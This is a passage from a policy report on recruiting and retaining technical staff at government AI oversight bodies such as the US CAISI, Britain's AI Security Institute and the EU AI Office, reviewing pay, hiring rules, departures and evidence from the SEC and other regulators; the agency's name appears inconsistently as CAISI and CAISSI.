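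IFP's estimate is also uncertain. IFP wants CAISI to grow, and the cost depends on how thoroughly CAISI carries out tasks that the plan describes only briefly. The estimate is close to AISI's budget of about $88 million, but this is weak confirmation because IFP used AISI's staffing as a guide. Even the limited version would cost far more than CAISI has.

The small budget is largely a political choice. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose main research account holds about $1.1 billion. IFP estimates that managers can redirect roughly 70 percent of it. The full $84 million would take about 11 percent of that money and leave less for NIST's other research.

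### The European AI Office

The AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand documents and access to models, appoint independent experts to evaluate those models, and fine their providers.

In 2024, the Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. Only one of its five units was for AI safety. Even when fully staffed, the office could therefore have fewer people able to test a frontier model than AISI does. It also has to use the EU institutions' standard pay scales, which were not designed to compete with AI developers.

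A shortage of experts affects an oversight body differently depending on its legal powers. A developer can refuse to give AISI a model, however many testers AISI has. It can't lawfully refuse the AI Office, but the office needs experts who can tell whether a company's documents are complete and whether its tests would have found a serious danger. Without them, the office might have to rely on the company's interpretation of its own evidence.

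### The federal pay ceiling

Most US federal employees could earn a salary of no more than $195,200 in 2025, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Bonuses could raise the total to $250,600, and only a few special arrangements allow more. The institute supports the Trump administration and is lobbying for easier hiring, but these ceilings are official figures.

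*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the ordinary federal pay ceiling (about $390,000) and senior researchers five times the ceiling (about $976,000) or more. These amounts are close to Kidd's figures for safety researchers at frontier developers. Some new PhDs receive much more. An offer of $700,000, within the range Sternlicht reported in 2025, is 3.6 times the ceiling.

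Researchers who join a government may give up more than salary, because they may also have to sell shares in AI companies to avoid a conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining AISI, which he had helped to found. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. New shares issued in between would have diluted an early stake, but Hogarth still gave up far more than a salary.

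But the pay ceiling cannot explain why CAISSI is so much smaller than AISI. AISI's usual maximum salary of £145,000 (about $195,000) is almost identical to the federal ceiling, yet AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is imperfect because salaries are generally higher in Washington than in London and the United States has more AI companies competing for staff. Still, a $10 million budget would limit CAISSI to about 28 people even if every candidate accepted an offer.

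Pay would matter more if Congress removed that limit. IFP expects CAISSI would have to pay its senior researchers more than the ordinary pay ceiling, which would use up part of any new money. If CAISSI paid everyone $350,000, roughly what Kidd thinks a junior engineer at a frontier developer earns, and overheads per person stayed the same, each employee would cost about $505,000. At that rate, $84 million would support 166 people instead of 240.

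### Slow hiring and security checks

FAS and the America First Policy Institute both say that federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit technical people quickly. The Interior Department lost applicants during the oil boom because its hiring was slow. For technical AI jobs, however, the government's personnel office is letting agencies skip most of the usual procedure until 2028. The policy institute acknowledges that this makes it easier to choose between candidates, but says that attracting good ones is harder.

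Many technologists seem willing to work for the government for a while. The US Tech Force, which places people in federal agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for cohorts of 1,000. Expressing interest requires no commitment, and few of these people are likely to have worked on a frontier model. But the response makes it less plausible that aversion to government work is the main obstacle to recruitment, even though AI PhDs ranked government last in the 2020 CSET survey.

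There is less evidence on security vetting. FAS expects that testers could do much of their work without classified information, though they might need clearance to check whether a model could leak a particular secret. Vetting will probably become a bigger obstacle, because an executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Researchers without clearance, including many foreign citizens, could not do that work.

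### Why people left

None of the best-documented departures was a move to a better-paid job.

| Who | When | What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently hired NIST staff | February 2025 | The government planned to dismiss up to 500 people | Cuts across the federal government |
| Collin Burns, CAISSI director | April 2026 | Lost the job within days | Ties to Anthropic, according to news reports |
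| Chris Fall, CAISSI director | July 2026 | Resigned after three months | Unclear; a Commerce official called the post temporary |
| Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer | September 2026 | Gave up full-time roles but became vice-chair | Personal circumstances |
| Three senior CAISSI officials | October 2026 | The administration planned to move them to the White House | Poor coordination with the Commerce Department |

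The 2025 cuts targeted probationary staff, who were still in a trial period. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and Fortune (2025) that the total could reach 500 of about 3,400 staff. Such cuts especially damage a new organisation, because most of its experts have arrived recently. Lawfare argued that the dismissals would undermine the president's aim of leading the world in AI. These articles describe a plan, so they don't establish how many AI testers left. But a researcher choosing between a government job and a company's offer would have learned that the government job might not be secure.

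Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the move into government was the reverse of a talent drain. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* states that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* relays a similar account from The Hill, which attributed the decision to the White House. The two versions disagree about whether Burns had properly started, but in both the government turned away someone who had accepted the job.

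The case also shows a problem that higher pay would not solve. Few people understand frontier models without having worked for a developer, and several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hogarth could remove a financial conflict by selling shares, but researchers can't change where they have worked. If a government distrusts one of the main developers, it rules out some of the best-qualified candidates.

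Fall's resignation is harder to interpret. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Quartz (2026) noted that the department gave no reason for the departure. Officials have an interest in making a sudden resignation look planned, but their explanation is plausible if the search for a successor really was under way. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but in November CAISI still had no permanent head, and Raman was running it as well as NIST.

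Leung's case is simpler. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason for the change of role. Leung also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, not a job at an AI company. AISI has changed directors this year too. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, and de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors in November. A change of leaders at a body with secure funding is less disruptive than a vacancy at one whose role is in doubt.

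The three CAISSI officials were staying in government. They were to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the adviser and the director to help manage CAISSI. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

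These cases are unrepresentative because the press reports on directors, whose jobs depend heavily on politics. The Associated Press mentions other departures from CAISI, and some of those people may well have left for better pay. Low pay may also have kept others from applying. Politics and budgets best explain CAISI's recent troubles, but pay may still have a large effect on who works there.

### Where federal AI officials go next

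Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, examined the careers of 27 former federal chief AI officers, who had overseen their agencies' use of AI. It found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than changing them, which is some evidence that officials don't commonly use such posts to break into the AI industry.

However, the finding doesn't rule out a revolving door, because someone who returned to a technology company would still be continuing an existing career. Chief AI officers are also mainly managers, and a developer has more reason to recruit someone who can find flaws in its models than someone who ran a department's AI policy.

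With only 27 people in the study, even a clear majority is a rough guide to what others will do. If 20 of the 27, or 74 percent, had continued their earlier careers, and the 27 were a random sample from a much larger group, the true share could easily be anywhere from 54 to 89 percent. The study is more useful for describing the people who held these posts early on than for predicting what testers at CAISSI or AISI will do.

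### What thin staffing changes in practice

A government body with too few testers has to leave more testing to companies. Suppose a thorough test takes ten people six weeks, and a body has 20 testers. Working without a break, they could test about 17 models a year. If developers released 30, the body would have to skip 13, test all of them less thoroughly, or accept the companies' own results for some. The United States already relies heavily on companies. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check their compliance.

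Borrowed staff can fill some of the gaps. AISI takes some people on temporary secondment from other employers, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outside experts to become guest researchers. IFP regards temporary transfers as a stopgap that would not be enough even for its limited version of CAISSI. The main US scheme for such loans draws on universities, nonprofits and government-funded research centres, so it can strengthen an oversight body by weakening public-interest research elsewhere, at least until the person returns. Using contractors from industry avoids this drawback, but a firm that tests models for the government may also want developers as clients.

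Shortages of testers also cause delays, though some delays have other causes. The US cybersecurity agency, which helps to protect power grids and other vital systems, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP, so more testers would not have helped. But the White House's request in September would have made Britain wait for American reviewers. Under such a rule, a shortage of testers in Washington would delay the work of AISI's much larger staff in London.

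CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations, apparently because it was ordered to rather than because it lacked staff to write them. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd's office released a letter about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop. Budd pointed out that its earlier work had exposed serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and had helped American businesses decide what to use. In May, CAISI had also removed from its website the details of agreements under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit models for testing before release.

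AISI keeps much of its research private too, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. There are good reasons to withhold a method for getting weapon instructions out of a model. But if an oversight body publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tested a model or how thoroughly.

Secrecy could also make recruitment harder. FAS argues that a government laboratory could attract researchers from industry, even at lower pay, by letting them publish and choose important problems. The biologists Stern studied accepted lower salaries for similar freedoms. Under the present restrictions, a researcher who joins CAISSI would take the lower salary but couldn't publish the results.

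## Policies for keeping skilled people in public work

Of these policies, higher pay has the strongest evidence, because economists have tested it in a randomised experiment. Evidence for the others ranges from careful comparisons between agencies to an employer's own account of its success.

### Who applies when a government pays more

In 2011, the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 people to help local authorities improve public services in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive as an experiment. The government advertised the jobs through colleges in 106 places. In 65, chosen at random, the adverts offered 5,000 pesos a month, and in the other 41 they offered 3,750. Because the wages were assigned randomly, any consistent difference between the two groups of applicants was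 probably due to the wage.

J-PAL, a network of economists who run experiments, summarizes one in which applicants for public jobs saw different wages in *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that measured their intelligence, personality and attachment to public service. Those who had seen the higher wage scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test, enough to move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. They had also earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs, so the higher wage attracted people with better outside options.

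Applicants at the higher wage also scored slightly better on public-service motivation, by 0.09 standard deviations, so the higher pay did not attract people who cared less about public service. J-PAL suggests that private employers may value the same traits that draw people to public work.

The economists then offered jobs to randomly chosen qualified applicants. Of those offered the lower wage, 43 percent accepted, compared with 58 percent at the higher wage. The economists estimate that a 1 percent rise in pay would increase the number of people the government could hire by about 2 percent.

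Higher pay mattered most for the least attractive posts. At the lower wage, people were 50 percentage points less likely to accept a job in the least developed municipality than in the most developed one. At the higher wage, a municipality's level of development made no difference.

These results don't show what happens when an employer pays a small fraction of the market rate. The lower offer was 12 percent below the average of 4,276 pesos that applicants had earned in their last jobs, and the higher offer was 17 percent above it. Oversight bodies are unlikely to offer AI researchers 17 percent more than they could earn at a frontier developer.

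The experiment also didn't follow the recruits to see how well they worked. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an experiment on recruitment for a new government health job in Zambia, tracked its recruits' performance. People attracted by a civil service career were more skilled and ambitious than those attracted by the chance to do good, and they delivered more services and produced better health outcomes. This experiment tested career prospects rather than salary, but it suggests that public employers lose good candidates if they appeal only to people's willingness to sacrifice.

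### The SEC's pay reform

At the height of the internet boom, the SEC was losing staff about twice as fast as the rest of the US government. Bank regulators, which could set their own salaries, paid up to 40 percent more for similar work, according to *Pay Parity Implementation*, the SEC's plan for a new pay system. In autumn 2001, the SEC interviewed almost 500 final-year law students and considered about a third of them highly attractive candidates. Roughly half of those declined a second interview, and most who got offers turned them down. Even if the SEC had made an offer to everyone who came back, it would have hired only about 40.

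Congress let the SEC set its own salaries, and the new pay system began in May 2002. The average raise was 14.18 percent, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission and National Treasury Employees Union*, a Federal Labor Relations Authority decision in a dispute over the system.

The SEC's own figures show how many people left each year before the reform.

| Fiscal year | SEC attorneys | All permanent SEC staff | All permanent federal staff |
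|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 15.2% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| 1999 | 13.5% | 13.7% | 7.1% |
| 2000 | 17.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| 2001 | 9.9% | 8.5% | 6.4% |

Turnover kept falling after that. Hillman (2003), in *Securities and Exchange Commission*, testified for GAO that the rate among attorneys, accountants and examiners fell from 9 percent in 2001 to 6 percent in 2002 and about 4 percent by mid-2003. But the steepest fall came before the new system existed. The SEC partly credited a smaller pay rise that the government's personnel office approved in March 2001. The internet bust had also begun by then and would have reduced the number of private jobs for securities lawyers. Hillman likewise thought both pay and the economy could explain the later fall.

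Over the longer term, SEC retention has improved. Turnover of 6.4 percent in 2022 was the highest in a decade, according to The Block's *Government report* (2022), but less than half the rate in 2000. Financial markets boomed more than once between those years, so a weak job market cannot explain the whole improvement. Other changes might. The SEC expanded flexible hours and working from home at about the same time as it raised pay, and GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) found that attrition had declined across the federal financial regulators since 1990.

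The SEC had complained about the higher salaries at bank regulators, but that audit also found that few people moved from one regulator to another. Of the 15,627 people who left the nine agencies voluntarily between 1990 and 2006, 86 percent left the federal government altogether. Matching the bank regulators' pay therefore probably helped mainly by making SEC jobs more competitive with private ones.

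Pay did less to solve the SEC's recruiting problems. The agency received money for 842 new posts, and in July 2003 Congress exempted accountants, economists and examiners from the usual competitive hiring rules. A year later, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), the SEC was still struggling to find accountants, partly because hiring remained slow and some candidates didn't want to move to Washington. In response, the SEC hired a recruitment firm and let some accountants work elsewhere.

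In 1992, the SEC began paying experienced attorneys and accountants about 10 percent above base pay, which reduced turnover for a while. From 1994, other federal staff received annual rises linked to where they lived, but people on the SEC's special rates were not eligible, so their advantage gradually disappeared. A public employer that sets a premium for AI researchers would similarly need to review it often, especially while company pay is rising fast.

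### Performance pay can drive people out

The SEC's new system also replaced nearly automatic raises with raises based on performance. In *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026) studied nine US financial regulators, including the SEC, that made this change between 1981 and 2006. Because the agencies switched in different years, the economists could compare each one, from three years before its reform to three years after, with others that had not recently changed their pay systems.

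Performance pay increased voluntary exits by 43 to 57 percent. By the lower estimate, an agency that normally loses 80 of its 1,000 staff a year would lose about 114. Nearly all of the increase was among people under 60, so early retirement doesn't explain it. A separate 2004 reform for senior federal executives increased exits by about 40 percent.

This is compatible with the fall in turnover at the SEC. The estimate combines nine agencies and compares their exits with those at other agencies in the same years, so it could show a rise even while a weak job market reduced exits everywhere. The SEC also gave its staff a large average raise, whereas Chen and colleagues found no significant change in average pay across the agencies they studied.

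Performance pay made people work harder, at least on tasks that employers could count. The share of regulators who worked on a new rule in a given year rose by more than 60 percent relative to the average. This work may have made them more attractive to private employers. Regulators who left after the reforms had starting salaries in their new jobs at least 53 percent higher than those of comparable people who left other agencies, though the data provider estimated these salaries from job titles, employers and locations.

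Staff also disliked the risks of the new system, under which large pay cuts became more common. More people left agencies where staff considered evaluations less transparent. Those who had given up a lot of pay to join the government were more likely to stay than those who had given up little. Some of those who left had performed poorly under the old system, so the reforms didn't simply drive out the best people.

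An AI oversight body should be careful with performance pay for the same reasons. A tester who spends six months looking for a dangerous ability and finds nothing may have done excellent work. If managers rewarded testers for the number of flaws they found, testers could neglect the harder searches. A good record of finding flaws would also help them get a job at a developer.

### When the better-paid job becomes less lucrative

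Governments could also try to narrow the pay gap by lowering private-sector pay. US regulators did this to stock analysts in the early 2000s, though their aim was to stop banks from rewarding analysts for overly optimistic research. They barred investment banks from linking analysts' pay to revenue from the banks' other business. At one large bank, the median bonus fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, adjusted for inflation, while the median base salary stayed at about $175,000.

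Guan, Li, Lu and Wong (2019) tested whether the best analysts left as a result, and summarised their study for the Cato Institute. At investment banks, the share of star analysts who left the profession rose from 5.1 percent before the rules to 11.8 percent afterward. At firms with little or no investment banking, which the rules hardly affected, star analysts were no more likely to leave than before. The effect was also stronger for analysts covering industries that brought in more investment banking revenue. Lower pay is therefore a convincing explanation for the departures.

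Few of these analysts are likely to have gone into public work. Of those who left after the rules, 31.1 percent joined hedge funds, private equity firms or venture capital firms, compared with 24.1 percent of those who left before. About 37 of every 1,000 star analysts moved to such firms after the rules, up from 12 before.

A limit on AI companies' pay might similarly send researchers to hedge funds or to companies in other countries. After the 2008 crash, MIT graduates who might have joined banks seem to have gone mainly to software companies. Public employers gain from lower private pay only if they are workers' next best choice. Reducing analysts' pay also seems to have deprived investors of useful information, since share prices had responded more to the departed stars' research than to that of their replacements.

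### How AISI pays and hires

The AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a technical allowance to a much lower base salary. Its job advert, *Expression of Interest*, lists the full pay scale. The last column is calculated from AISI's pension contribution, which is 28.97 percent of base pay.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
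| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The allowance lets AISI pay technical staff far more without changing base salaries. AISI also makes no pension contributions on the allowance, which limits the cost. If pensions covered the whole salary, someone at level 7 would cost AISI about £20,400 more a year. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 increases only the allowance, so it adds nothing to a person's pension.

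AISI bases pay on the scope of the job and the person's experience, which avoids some of the risks of performance pay. It also offers access to models before their release and plenty of computing power, which a university may not be able to match. Researchers have opportunities to publish and can pursue uncertain ideas without pressure to improve a product.

Hiring rules were another obstacle. British civil service jobs must normally be filled through fair and open competition, which takes time. AI companies often have people start work about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024, AISI asked the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help.

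The law allows exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI's parent department argued that the work was urgent and that it could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. The commission then tried a new kind of exception, the Class Approval, which lets AISI hire a limited number of people for certain types of job without open competition, as long as they pass several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports on how it uses the approvals, and the commission checks that it has met the conditions. The commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for more senior jobs.

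AISI started with a small number of hires, and the commission raised the limit once it was satisfied with the results. The commission has since given similar approvals to other organisations. Jade Leung of AISI said the process helped AISI compete for people whom employers around the world wanted.

AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, so the combination of higher pay, faster hiring and interesting work has evidently attracted people. Nobody has published an estimate of how much each factor contributed. The Civil Service Commission doesn't report how many people AISI hired through the approvals, how quickly they started or how long they stayed. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so they may do more for recruitment than for retention.

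It is also unclear where the recruits would otherwise have worked. In October 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research institute, advertised a senior post, *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*, at £96,000 to £115,000. AISI's highest salary is 26 percent above the top of that range. Some of AISI's recruits may therefore come from other public research, in which case hiring them would strengthen oversight without increasing the number of people in public work.

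AISI could copy the Mexican experiment by randomly varying the allowance in adverts for similar jobs, to find out whether another £10,000 attracts better applicants. It could also ask people who turn down an offer where they went instead.

### Routes into the US government

The US government can already hire AI specialists in several ways. NIST, which runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had its own pay bands since the 1980s, which give its managers more freedom to set starting salaries than managers at most agencies have. The government also uses a simplified hiring procedure for technical AI jobs, the US Tech Force and NIST's guest researcher scheme.

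The House bill's provision for critical technical experts at CAISSI is still a proposal. Members of Congress have also proposed a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST that could help pay for fellowships and visiting experts. Similar foundations already support the National Institutes of Health and other federal agencies.

None of these routes has evidence as good as the Mexican experiment. The closest precedent for faster hiring is the SEC's 2003 exemption, and the agency still had trouble finding accountants a year later. Hiring might have been slower without the exemption, but a quicker process helps little if suitable people don't want the job or don't want to live where it is.

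Short terms may attract people who would never choose a government career, but they leave little time for useful work. If vetting and training take six months, a two-year term leaves 18 months for useful work, compared with six months in a one-year term. The US Tech Force would therefore help AI testing more if it sent testers for two years.

A foundation could avoid federal pay limits, but gifts from AI companies or their staff would create the same conflict of interest as at a nonprofit that tests models. A rule against donations from companies under review would reduce this risk, though it would exclude some of the richest potential donors.

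None of these schemes protects staff from deliberate cuts. By September 2025, the SEC had been setting its own salaries for more than twenty years. Gillison, a Reuters journalist, reported in March 2026 that nearly one in five SEC staff had left by then, largely because of the Trump administration's campaign to reduce the federal workforce.

### Chairs, joint appointments and computers for universities

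Canada was one of the first countries to set aside money to keep AI researchers. In 2017, its government committed C$125 million to a national AI strategy and asked CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to run it. Canada CIFAR AI Chairs give scientists several years of research funding, and most of these scientists work at universities linked to institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Professorships give universities up to €5 million over five years to recruit a leading researcher from abroad, and some of the professorships are for AI.

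Both programmes pay for research teams and equipment as well as the professor. This makes sense if people leave universities for reasons besides salary, as Curtis's 1982 survey suggested. A professor who can hire good students and buy enough computing time has less reason to join a company, even if the company pays several times as much.

The number of chairs a government has filled is a poor measure of retention. Some holders would have stayed anyway, and the German programme is designed to bring people in from other countries, so it may move researchers between countries without increasing the number in public research worldwide. A better test would compare where people who won a chair and people who narrowly missed one were working ten years later. No such comparison seems to exist for either programme.

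A chair also doesn't guarantee that someone works only for a university. Joelle Pineau held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at McGill University while leading AI research at Facebook, now Meta. She remained a professor and could still supervise students, but in a count of chairs, hers would count the same as one held by a full-time academic.

Joint appointments like Pineau's may be the only way to keep some professors. Professors who hold them can apparently keep doing good research, but they may be more committed to academia than those who leave, so their example doesn't prove that the arrangement keeps them there. Joint appointments also take time away from teaching and make a professor less suitable as an independent critic of the company.

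Governments can also give researchers access to computers that universities couldn't afford alone. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain has built a large AI supercomputer called Isambard-AI in Bristol. Here too, data on whether researchers stay in public work are missing. The best precedent is the equipment that NSF bought for computing departments in the 1980s, though it is hard to tell how much that equipment did to end the shortage of professors.

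Public computers will probably help most with research that needs a moderate amount of computing, such as testing models that anyone can download. They are unlikely to retain someone who wants to train the largest models, because companies spend far more than any university programme. They also can't give researchers access to a company's unreleased models. That access would require an agreement or a law.

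### Fellowships and grants for safety research

Fellowships bring new people into safety research at a fairly low cost. A year's salary of $300,000 at a nonprofit such as METR would cover the stipends and computing budgets of 11 participants in the MATS fellowship, but not their housing, meals or mentors. Most MATS graduates who answered its survey were still working on safety, although many had wanted to do so before they joined.

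Fellowships don't directly provide the senior researchers whom safety organisations most need, and adding fellows may take up more of those researchers' time. A grant that pays an experienced person to supervise others for five years could do more to relieve the shortage than another dozen fellowships, but it would cost much more because the organisation would have to compete with a developer's offer.

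Governments can fund safety and public-interest research without hiring the researchers. AISI's Alignment Project offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million, and Canada and Germany have promised money to LawZero. Grants avoid civil service pay limits, so a nonprofit can use them to offer salaries closer to those at AI developers. But if many funders compete for a small number of senior researchers, some of the money will only raise salaries.

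Funders could offer financial help to people who promise to stay. The SEC repays part of its employees' student loans if they agree to work there for another three years. In fiscal year 2004 it made 384 repayments worth about $3.3 million, or roughly $8,600 each. Officials told GAO that few people left before the three years were up. The repayments cost much less than a large raise, but people who already planned to stay were the most likely to sign up. A few thousand dollars is also unlikely to stop someone from accepting a million-dollar job.

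### Conflicts of interest, unequal pay and cooling-off rules

Borrowing staff from AI companies can bring in recent knowledge, but these staff usually expect to return to their employer, so they might hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass it. Forbidding them to test their employer's models solves only part of the problem, because they could still learn a competitor's secrets. Staff borrowed from universities or nonprofits usually have fewer such conflicts.

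Special pay can cause disputes with other staff. At level 4, an AISI researcher can earn £95,000, about twice what a colleague on the same base salary earns without an allowance. At the SEC, a dispute between management and the staff union over the new pay system went to the Federal Labor Relations Authority. The government's personnel office had opposed separate pay for the SEC from the start because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*, it feared that different systems would fragment the civil service and make it harder for staff to move between agencies.

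Governments can limit the revolving door with cooling-off rules, which restrict what people may do for a time after they leave government. Critics worry that these rules discourage people from joining. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies a US rule that bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on official matters for one year. The rule applies only to officials whose salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021.

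Many officials deliberately keep their salaries just below the threshold. Using records of 22 million federal employees, the economists found unusually large clusters of salaries just below it in 33 agencies. They estimate that about half of the staff in those agencies respond to the rule, giving up $6,400 on average to keep their job options open. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its cluster appeared only in 2014, which makes it much more likely that the rule caused the clustering.

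When the SEC lost its exemption, its attorneys above the threshold became more active in enforcement, which suggests that the hope of a private job had made some of them lenient. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues found more evidence of hard work than of leniency among SEC lawyers, but they studied cases that had already reached court. Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at the amount of enforcement, so they can detect leniency that kept cases from being brought.

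The economists then used a model to estimate what other rules would do.

| Change | Leniency | People willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the restriction to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish the restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | −50% | −4.1% |

By this estimate, a two-year restriction would put off only about 0.13 percent of people, but it would hardly reduce leniency, because officials could still avoid it by staying below the threshold. Catching lenient officials more often would do far more good and deter far more people. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* summarises another version of the study, in which the estimated loss from a tighter restriction was similar, at 0.14 percent.

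These numbers come from a model of the whole federal workforce, so they are a weak guide to AI testers, whose pay gap is much larger. A rule that restricts only contact with a tester's former agency would have little effect on one who joins a developer to do research, since that job may never require such contact. A complete ban on working for developers would be a much greater burden on testers and could stop good candidates from applying. An oversight body could reduce its risks with less burden by taking people off any work that involves a company once they start discussing a job with it.

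The table lists the policies roughly in order of the strength of their evidence.

| Policy | Evidence | Effect | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher starting pay | Randomised experiment in Mexico | Abler applicants, no loss of motivation, more accepted offers | Salaries; untested where private pay is many times higher |
| Performance pay | Comparison of nine US regulators over time | More measurable work, but 43–57% more exits | Loss of staff; neglect of work that is hard to measure |
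| Lower pay in the competing job | Comparison of analysts at affected and unaffected firms | More star analysts left, many for investment funds | Public employers may gain nobody |
| Cooling-off rules | Salary records and a model | A longer restriction deters few people and barely reduces leniency | A complete ban could deter many more |
| Pay closer to that of other regulators | SEC turnover before and after 2002 | Turnover fell and stayed lower, partly for other reasons | Disputes with staff; separate pay systems |
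| Loan repayment in return for service | SEC staffing records | Few people left early | Pays some people who would have stayed anyway |
| Technical allowance and Class Approvals | AISI's growth and officials' accounts | AISI recruited specialists; retention unknown | Unequal pay; may draw people from other public research |
| Faster federal hiring | The SEC's experience after 2003 | Accountant posts remained hard to fill | Less open competition |
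| Safety fellowships | Surveys of former participants | Most respondents stayed in safety research | Use up senior researchers' time |
| University chairs and computing power | Numbers of chairs and the 1980s equipment programme | Effect on retention unknown | May move people between countries instead of keeping them in public work |
| Joint appointments | Studies of professors who work with companies | Good research continues; effect on retention unknown | Less teaching time and independence |
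| Safety research grants | Amounts committed | Effect on retention unknown | May raise salaries more than staff numbers |
| US Tech Force and guest researchers | Expressions of interest | Effect on AI testing unknown | Short stays and conflicts of interest |
| Foundation to support NIST | None yet; only proposed | Unknown | Dependence on donors |
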